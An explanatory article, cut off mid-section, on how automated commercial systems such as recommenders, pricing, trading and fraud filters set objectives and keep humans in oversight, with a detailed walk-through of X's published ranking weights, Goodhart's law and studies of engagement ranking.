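# Objective functions and human oversight in automated commercial decision systems

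## What is a fully automated commercial decision, and where do people remain in it?

Businesses use software to make many routine decisions about customers and markets. Such a decision is fully automated when the software computes the outcome and puts it into effect without a person approving that outcome first. The software does not have to use artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data.

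Automated commercial decisions take several everyday forms. A recommender system, which selects and orders content on a social network or streaming service, puts one post at the top of a user's feed. An airline's pricing software quotes a fare to someone searching for a flight. A trading algorithm sends an exchange an order to buy shares. A bank's fraud filter declines a card at a shop till. Each outcome takes effect within seconds, and the customer rarely deals with an employee.

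### The parts of a decision system

All four systems combine a prediction, an objective function, constraints and a decision rule. The prediction estimates something unknown, such as the chance that a purchase is fraudulent. The objective function is the quantity that designers build the system to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a limit that the system must respect whatever its objective would favour, and the decision rule turns scores into actions. Typical versions look like this:

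| Decision | Prediction | Objective function | Example of a constraint | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a post | Chance that this user will click, like, reply or keep watching | Highest combined score for predicted actions | No posts that break platform rules | Fill the feed from the highest score down |
| Quote a fare | Number of buyers at each price | Highest expected revenue or profit | A minimum and maximum fare | Quote the best-scoring price |
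| Send an order | Price movements and the cost of trading | Highest trading profit, or lowest cost of completing a large order | A maximum order size | Send the order when the expected gain exceeds the cost |
| Decline a card | Chance of fraud | Lowest combined cost of fraud and lost sales | A cap on blocked legitimate purchases | Block above a set score |

Predictions and objectives are easy to confuse because the same software usually contains both. Suppose two banks agree that a £100 purchase has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, so approving it has an expected loss of £5. The first bank estimates that turning away a legitimate customer costs it £10. Blocking the purchase then has an expected cost of £9.50 (95% of £10), so the bank approves it. The second bank estimates that cost at £2, which reduces the expected cost of blocking to £1.90, so it blocks the purchase despite making the same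 prediction.

Constraints can enter at several points. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical recommender in which moderation removes forbidden items before scoring, and a later step can reorder the scored items so that one topic or source does not fill the feed. Product teams also set guardrails, which are numerical limits on how far a later change to the product may reduce a measure they want to protect. These guardrails constrain the engineers who modify the system and do not check individual posts.

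### Four places for a person

People can choose the objective, approve each decision, watch the running system and stop it, or review its decisions afterwards.

Of the decisions people still make, the choice of objective comes first and has the widest effect. A recommender usually ranks items with a value model, a formula that combines predictions of several user actions into one score, with a weight for how much each action counts. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees typically pick these weights. They draw on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which compare results between groups of users given different versions of a product. Each weight then affects every feed the system assembles until someone changes it.

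In a human-in-the-loop system, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. The person can also override the system by replacing its decision with another. The main limit on this arrangement is how many cases people can review. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case gets through 960 in an eight-hour shift, so a fraud filter that handles a million payments a day would need more than a thousand reviewers each day to approve them all. Firms that want human approval therefore tend to reserve it for a small share of cases.

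A human on the loop watches the running system and can intervene, but does not approve each decision. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted by the EDPS, argued in 1983 that an operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. Someone supervising a trading algorithm therefore watches total positions and losses. This makes the power to stop the system more important than the power to correct one output. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Trading firms have a more specialised version, the kill switch, which cancels outstanding orders at once. They also use hard blocks, which are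 limits that stop an order automatically and that the trader cannot override.

Reviewing a decision afterwards can change later decisions, though it cannot prevent the one reviewed. The same EDPS checklist suggests that auditors sample a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and include different types of outcome. Including different outcomes matters a good deal for a fraud filter, because auditors who looked only at blocked payments would find legitimate customers whom the filter had turned away but miss every fraud it had let through.

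The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This reasoning is persuasive for a loan application that can wait a few hours, but much less so for a feed that loads in under a second or an order that reaches an exchange in a fraction of that, because there is almost no time to intervene. Practical control over these faster systems has to come mostly from setting the objective and constraints, being able to stop the system, and reviewing its decisions later.

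Definitions of "human in the loop" vary. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI distinguish human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop from human-in-command, which covers the wider choice of whether, when and how to use a system. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies the term to any process or design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration. That definition would cover both a firm whose staff approve every payment and one whose staff glance at a monthly chart. The narrower sense is more useful for identifying who could have prevented a given outcome. Data protection law has a separate test, which is whether human involvement in the decision was meaningful.

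For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, surveyed firms about their use of AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, a recent kind of software that carries out tasks in several steps, and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they described their own practices. These figures do not measure how many orders conventional trading algorithms already send without individual approval, so they are not evidence that people approve most trades.

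### Oversight and accountability

Oversight means that somebody monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Accountability means that a named person or firm must explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. Either can exist without the other. For example, a contractor may review blocked payments without having any obligation to the customers, and a bank may have to compensate a customer for a decision that no employee saw.

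A firm can add a reviewer and then blame that reviewer when things go wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against using a human presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: operators need a technical means of intervening, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The firm controls most of these, since it designs the screens, sets the workload and decides what happens to an employee who overrules the software too often, so its responsibility can hardly end when it appoints a reviewer. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should trace the underlying causes of failures and keep decision logs that make this possible.

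Financial firms and their regulators disagree about who should be responsible for AI. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, including financial firms, AI vendors, and central banks and other regulators. Regulators most often said that primary responsibility should fall on the regulated financial institution (38%), but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to settle responsibility case by case (35% and 39%), which leaves a customer with a complaint unsure whom to pursue.

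### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Whoever chooses an objective function has to choose something measurable. A platform may want to show people posts they will be glad to have read, but its records contain clicks and viewing time. It uses these as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer cares about. Stray and colleagues observe that most metrics in recommender systems are proxies.

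Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The better-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A small calculation shows the mildest form. Give each post a true value G, which the platform cannot observe, and a proxy score M, which it can. Let

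M = G + ξ,

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is random noise, independent of G. Both G and ξ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and equal variance. Now take a post with score m. True value and noise have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each must account for the same share of it. The shares add up to m, and therefore

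E[G | M = m] = m/2.

The expected true value of a selected post is half its proxy score. In general, the fraction is the variance of the true value, G, divided by the combined variance of G and the noise, ξ. If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, the fraction would be a quarter.

Selecting posts by the proxy still helps. If true value has a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among ten posts has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true value of 1.1, compared with zero for a post picked at random. Among a thousand posts, the figures rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The selected post is better, but its score overstates its true value by about twice as much, and the most valuable of the thousand posts would have an expected true value of about 3.2.

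Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and treats it as the easiest form to overcome because Bayes' rule gives the correct discount for noise. Both are partly right, because the discount corrects the estimate but does not recover the missing information. If every score is equally noisy, halving them all leaves the same post ranked first.

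The effect of selecting by a proxy score depends heavily on how the score's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how score and true value correlate among the top scorers as selection becomes stricter. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation stays positive and falls towards zero very slowly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than true value has, the correlation at the top can turn negative, in which case pushing the proxy higher does harm. For such heavy-tailed cases, the paper suggests that even an overall correlation of 0.9 may not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 49%, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that picks ten posts from a thousand candidates is selecting 1%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues, about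 general-purpose AI, that nobody can work out the distribution of the gap between goal and proxy without a mathematical expression of the true goal. The same problem makes it hard to establish whether a recommender's errors have heavy tails.

Manheim and Garrabrant list three more mechanisms, illustrated here with constructed commercial examples. In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy was reliable, as when a demand model fitted to fares between £50 and £200 recommends £900. In the causal form, an intervention changes the measure but not the goal. For example, a shop notices that satisfied customers seldom telephone, so it hides its number and receives fewer calls, but its customers are no happier. In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure for their own ends, as when a publisher writes a misleading headline to collect clicks or a fraudster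 keeps each purchase just small enough to pass.

### When the objective leaves something out

A proxy can also measure one thing accurately and leave out another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out the consequences for employment contracts. In its model, a worker has several tasks, or one task with several dimensions, and the employer can base pay on whatever it is able to measure. In the main case, how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on the total attention it takes, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

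Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. Factory piece rates carry the same risk, because a worker paid by the unit may produce more at lower quality, or wear out shared machines. In the model, the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure, which supports the critics' reasoning. If people will do some work without a bonus, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even where output can be measured well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

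A teacher on a fixed salary may care about curiosity even when it isn't rewarded, but a ranking formula accounts only for what it contains. If it contains only viewing time, it will rank a post with 61 predicted seconds above one with 60, even if the second would be far more useful to the reader. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes the limiting case, in which optimisation can cause arbitrarily large losses in whatever the proxy omits in return for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. Real systems seldom reach that extreme, because omitted qualities often rise along with measured ones and constraints rule out some of the worst trade-offs.

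In their 1991 analysis, Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe constraints as a substitute for performance incentives, and say that organisations use constraints extensively where performance is hard to assess. An employer who cannot measure a clerk's work well may forbid private business in office hours instead of offering a bonus. In software, a maximum fare or a cap on blocked legitimate purchases similarly protects something that would be lost if the system only optimised its objective function. The cap on blocked purchases itself requires measurement, however, because a bank can enforce it only if somebody finds out which blocked customers were honest.

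## How does a recommender system turn engagement into a ranked feed?

A recommender system on a social network ranks posts mainly by the engagement it predicts for them. Engagement means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. When someone opens the feed, the system collects candidate posts, removes ineligible ones, predicts how the user would respond to each of the rest, and combines those predictions into a score. It then sorts the posts by score, makes some adjustments and displays the feed without an employee reviewing it first.

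The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter), which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers, is an unusually well-documented example. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code.

### What X published

X released the code on 20 January 2026 and expanded it on 15 May and 13 August. Engineers use "weights" both for the numbers in a value model and for the far more numerous values that a neural network learns in training. In the table, "parameters" refers to the learned values.

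| Release | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Code for finding, filtering and scoring posts | Weights, trained model, training data, advertising code |
| May 2026 | A program that runs the main steps in order, a miniature trained model, content classifiers, code for placing ads | Weights, parameters of the full model, training data |
| August 2026 | Weights, code for training and running the full model, rules on which posts may appear | Parameters of the full model, users' data |

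X said it left the weights out of the January release "for security reasons". Twitter had disclosed them in 2023, when a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, pointed out that the January release also lacked the advertising code that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised ten days earlier.

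The trained model in the May release is tiny, with two layers and 256 numbers to represent each item (X, 2026). Outsiders can run it to see how the steps fit together, but its predictions are not the ones behind real feeds. In *X For You Feed Algorithm*, nisalrenuja (2026) went through the code and found that the weights were still missing because X keeps them as settings that staff can change while the system is running.

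Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X filled that gap in its August release by adding the production weights and the code it uses to train and run the model. An outsider can now see how X combines its predictions, but cannot calculate what X predicts for a particular user. An earlier criticism therefore still largely applies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget after the January release that more and more of the decision-making takes place inside neural networks, where even X's own engineers cannot fully follow it.

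### Finding and filtering candidates

X cannot run its largest model on every post for every user, so it first selects a smaller set of posts. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

For that search, Phoenix turns the user's profile and past engagement into a list of numbers called an embedding, and turns each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first for football and the second for cooking. A user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 with a football post at (1, 0) and 0.1 with a cooking post at (0, 1), so Phoenix retrieves the football post. In the real system, nobody labels the positions. Training adjusts the numbers until users' embeddings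 match those of the posts they tend to engage with.

This leaves a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code. Filters then constrain the ranking by removing duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts and subscriber-only posts the user cannot open. They also remove posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted.

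### Predicting actions and adding them up

Phoenix also ranks the remaining candidates, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI, to predict what a user will do next instead of the next word. In the May code, the model takes in a representation of the user, up to 128 of the user's past interactions and up to 32 candidate posts.

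X's documentation lists 15 predictions for each post. Eleven concern actions that X treats as favourable: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering and following the author. The other four concern choosing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The code has more outputs. nisalrenuja counted 22 in May, including estimates of viewing time, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the August total at about sixty.

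The model compares each candidate with the user's history but not with the other candidates. A post therefore receives the same prediction regardless of which posts accompany it, so X can store the scores. If the user refreshes the feed within three minutes, the software can reuse up to 750 stored candidates without running the model again.

The value model then reduces the predictions to a single number:

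score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of one action, wᵢ is its weight, and Σ means the software adds up the results for all the actions. The following example uses two posts and only three actions, with invented probabilities and weights. Likes have a weight of 1 and reports a weight of −100.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 2 |
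|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

With a reply weight of 10, post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19, and post B scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.29. Post B goes first because it is three times as likely to draw a reply. Cutting the reply weight to 2 puts post A first, and the two posts tie at a weight of 5. Whoever sets the weight can therefore change the order while the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

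X's production weights in August 2026 included the following:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share by other means | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Follow an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
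| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has already received. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reported that X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score. The size of a weight therefore partly reflects how rare an action is, and is a poor guide to how much X cares about it.

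Applying X's weights to the invented posts above gives Post A like, reply and report terms of 0.05, 0.05 and about −0.02, for a total of 0.08. Post B's terms are 0.02, 0.15 and −0.12, for a total of 0.05. Post A ranks higher only because the formula counts reports, and a difference of four predicted reports in every ten thousand views is enough to reverse the order.

A report can still affect other people's feeds indirectly, because X trains the model on past behaviour. According to code comments described by Antipov, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the user saw the post in the home feed. That requirement makes it harder for a group to suppress a post by sharing its link and reporting it together. But moderation systems outside the formula might also use such reports, so they could still have an effect that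 the published code doesn't show.

### Adjustments after the sum

Sorting by this score alone could fill a feed with one prolific author. X therefore multiplies down each further post by the same person. The multiplier for an author's post, after k higher-ranked posts by that author, is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

so the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and no post falls below 25%. Suppose one author has posts scoring 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46. After the adjustment they score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and another followed author's post with a score of 0.35 moves up from fourth place to second.

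X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow, so only their original posts are exempt. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards fifteenth or sixteenth place. A final step replaces some high-scoring posts that closely resemble others, using a setting of 0.65 to balance score against variety.

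The software selects 50 posts but shows only 35, which leaves room for a last round of filters. These remove deleted posts, spam, and violent or gory material, and keep only one branch of any conversation. X applies stricter rules to strangers' posts than to posts from followed accounts. Its spam classifier for recommended posts catches as much spam as possible, even though it flags more legitimate posts as a result. X accepts these errors more readily when the user doesn't follow the author. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and nobody else. Social Media Today reported that X has begun testing a tool that lets some users download the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility. Finally, the software inserts ads and may reorder ordinary posts so that the ads appear only beside suitable ones.

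X says in its documentation that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics. This fairly describes how the system predicts engagement, because the transformer learns from users' histories without engineers telling it which properties of a post matter. It is less accurate for the later steps, where people chose the weights, the score reduction for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, the penalty for repeated authors, and the balance between score and variety.

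### Watch time at YouTube

A ranking formula can also rest on one main quantity. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, 2016) describes a model that estimated how long a user would watch a video, on average, each time YouTube showed it, including the times the user did not click. The engineers ranked videos by this estimate rather than by the chance of a click because ranking by clicks often promoted misleading videos that people soon abandoned.

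YouTube obtained the estimate by altering logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the number of showings with a click divided by the number without one. YouTube counted each showing without a click once and each showing with a click in proportion to the time watched.

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for an average of 300 seconds. The ordinary odds of a click are 20/980, or about 0.02. The weighted odds are (20 × 300)/980, or 6.1. The true average is 6,000 seconds over 1,000 showings, or 6.0 seconds, so the weighted odds are almost the same as expected watch time. In general,

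weighted odds = E[T] / (1 − P)

where E[T] is the expected watch time per showing and P is the chance of a click. The approximation is good when clicks are rare and poor when they are common. If half of all showings led to a click, the odds would be double the true watch time.

Suppose a second video has a misleading title, and draws 50 clicks from 1,000 showings but holds viewers for only 40 seconds. A system that ranks by clicks puts it first, because its click rate is 5% and the first video's is 2%. YouTube's system puts it second, because its weighted odds are only 2,000/950, or 2.1. The engineers didn't have to set separate weights for clicks and viewing time, but they did decide to count every second of viewing equally, whatever the user is watching, which is also a judgement about value. They also kept adjusting the final ranking formula in response to live A/B tests.

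YouTube later gave more importance to likes and dislikes, which Milli and colleagues describe as an effort to curb clickbait titles.

### Facebook's points for social interaction

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry", it gave each five times the weight of a like. In 2018 it reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook also adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected.

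The designers wanted to favour conversation over passive scrolling, but arguments also produce long comments. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the change was making divisive content spread and so encouraging publishers to produce it. Facebook's researchers also linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxic content. Facebook cut that weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020, according to a 2021 report by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus in *The Washington Post*. Facebook then no longer treated an angry reaction as a reason to show a post to more people.

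### Choosing the weights

Milli and colleagues propose three criteria for setting weights. Value-faithfulness is how well an action indicates that the user values the item on reflection. A like is more faithful than a click, because people click on many things they turn out not to want. Noisiness is the amount of error in predicting the action, which tends to be greater for actions with little past data. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for content creators to induce the action without improving their content.

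Their mathematical model has one user, and two producers competing for first place in the feed. If the prediction errors for different actions are independent, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ²

The weight on action j should be proportional to its value-faithfulness, VFⱼ, divided by the variance of its prediction error, σⱼ². Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.2, while clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.04. The relative weights are then 3 for likes and 5 for clicks. Clicks get more weight, although they are only a third as faithful, because the system predicts them much more accurately.

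The paper tested this rule on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, ranking each month's most-viewed links in 2017 with weights estimated from the month before. It treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value and judged other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". Weights based on value-faithfulness alone favoured "love" and "like", while weights that also accounted for noise favoured "love" and "wow". By the paper's own measure, the second set gave users more value than the first set or Facebook's actual weights. That measure assumes that "love" indicates value, which a platform would have to check by asking users.

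Strategy-robustness makes no difference to the user in this model. Both producers put the same effort into manipulation, so it cancels out and the better item is as likely to rank first as it would be without manipulation. Only the producers are worse off, because they have to make the effort. But the model assumes that manipulation leaves an item's value unchanged and is equally easy for both producers. In practice, a misleading headline makes an article worse, and a professional content farm can write one more easily than an amateur can, so a real platform has good reason to care about manipulation for its users' sake.

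*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's AI-assisted reading of X's code, describes labels that X added in November 2026 for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies. The public code doesn't include the final switch for this rule, so outsiders cannot confirm that it is in force.

### Testing and launching a change

These criteria narrow the choice of weights but still leave many options. Trying just five values for each of 15 weights would mean testing about 30 billion combinations. Staff therefore pick a few promising changes and compare them in A/B tests. Randomly assigning users to test groups makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in their behaviour is probably due to the change.

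Detecting a change in how often people take a rare action requires a very large test. If one feed in 10,000 leads to a report, a million feeds produce about 100 reports, and chance alone commonly moves that total by about 10 in either direction. A test of that size could easily miss a 5% rise in reports.

Results then go to a launch review, where product managers and engineers decide whether to release the change to everyone. Suppose a lower reply weight leads to 4% fewer replies and 10% fewer reports, with no change in time spent. The reviewers have to judge whether this is an improvement, because the test doesn't settle it. They may well approve the change if the team wanted calmer conversations, but if they have a guardrail that allows replies to fall by no more than 3%, they would have to reject it or make an exception.

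Companies also need A/B tests because the formula alone doesn't show what effect a change will have. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explained that this did not mean two to four times as many views, because the effect depended on the user, the post and how people reacted once they saw it. Twitter would have needed an A/B test to know the actual increase, and nobody outside the company could know it.

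Even a well-run test on users does not measure how producers respond. A publisher whose posts reach both groups in the test cannot write a separate headline for each, and may take months to learn which posts a new formula ranks higher. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on producers are possible, but that it is hard to keep them from interfering with the experiments on users. A change like Facebook's in 2018 could therefore look good in a short test and still encourage worse posts later.

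Staff at X recently reacted to a problem of this kind. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then the company's head of product, announced that X would show people's posts more often to "mutuals", accounts that follow each other. He said that the ranking system had lacked information about which accounts were mutuals and that replies had come to feel like a battleground with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He later told users, in a post quoted by 404 Media, that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to attract attention; angry replies were leading people to see more of it.

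Bier described the remedy as a "15x boost" to the reply prediction for friends' posts, but the August code only quadruples the usual reply weight, adding 15 to raise it from 5 to 20. The increase applies only to original posts by mutuals, so staff were choosing whose posts should benefit from replies rather than judging replies in general. If posts A and B in the earlier example both came from mutuals, B would now rank higher, by 0.50 to 0.23, whereas A would still rank higher if both came from other accounts.

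X has kept adjusting its weights since then. Mick found that it changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. "Not interested" therefore became weaker relative to a like, from 86 times its weight to 79, but stronger relative to sending a post by direct message, whose weight stayed at 5. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that X's vice-president of product has said its engineers will also consider code submitted by the public. An outsider could then propose a new formula, but X's staff would still decide whether to use it, and the software would apply it to every feed without further approval from them.

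## Does ranking by engagement give users what they value?

In a 2023 study, researchers asked Twitter users about individual tweets and found that ranking by engagement gave them slightly more of the posts they wanted than a chronological feed did. But users wanted the political posts it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Later experiments on live feeds have shown that changing the ranking can increase people's use of a platform without improving their wellbeing. It can also shift their political views even when they click as much as before.

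### The case for using behaviour

Engagement ranking assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. A platform records those choices for every post it displays, at almost no extra cost. Survey answers are much scarcer, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason that engagement is still the main target for ranking.

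Surveys are also noisy. Suppose a platform wants to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations in average satisfaction between two feeds. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the platform needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 4,400

answers for each feed. If one person in fifty responds, it has to question about 220,000 people per feed, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Clicks and viewing time come from everyone in the test.

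In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one. If they chose to stay longer, the simplest explanation is that they liked the feed better.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question that explanation with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips whenever the guests empty it. Some guests would rather the host took the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would not be a mistake, but the host cannot tell the two cases apart just by watching how fast the food goes.

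In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's view counts as the user's real interest. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

The user consumes one item after another. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average, and the time spent on that item would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q, and the impulsive self wants another item with probability p, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness". Whenever the impulsive self wants another item, the user continues without stopping to decide.

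A session therefore has an interested phase, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields v̄ − W per item. Impulse alone then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. In the following example, W is 1 and v̄ is 1.5.

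| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one raises the user's benefit to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. An A/B test that recorded only session length would show no difference between them. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions grow to 15 items, where the user's net benefit is zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this result to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

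Appealing to impulse is not always harmful, because a post that people find hard to resist may also be more worthwhile. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness, so that it equals 1.5 + 0.4p instead of 1.5. The user's benefit then peaks at p = 0.5, with sessions of 11 items. A platform that maximises session length extends sessions to about 18.6 items, where the benefit has fallen back to zero.

The model shows how engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them. People who underestimate how long they will stay might keep making visits that leave them worse off, and the platform would never see them quit.

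### What Twitter users said they wanted

To audit Twitter, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

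Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. This difference is very small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would get a higher rating than a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, participants rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The political tweets that the algorithm selected were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all tweets, the ranked feed contained more hostility towards the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side. Readers also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to increase happiness but reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that platforms keep whatever brings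 users back.

This is fairly good evidence that Twitter's ranking didn't give people the political tweets they wanted. It is weaker evidence about social media generally, since it covers one platform for two weeks and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Rating twenty tweets in a survey also differs from using a feed for months.

### Experiments on live feeds

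During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over periods of up to three months.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

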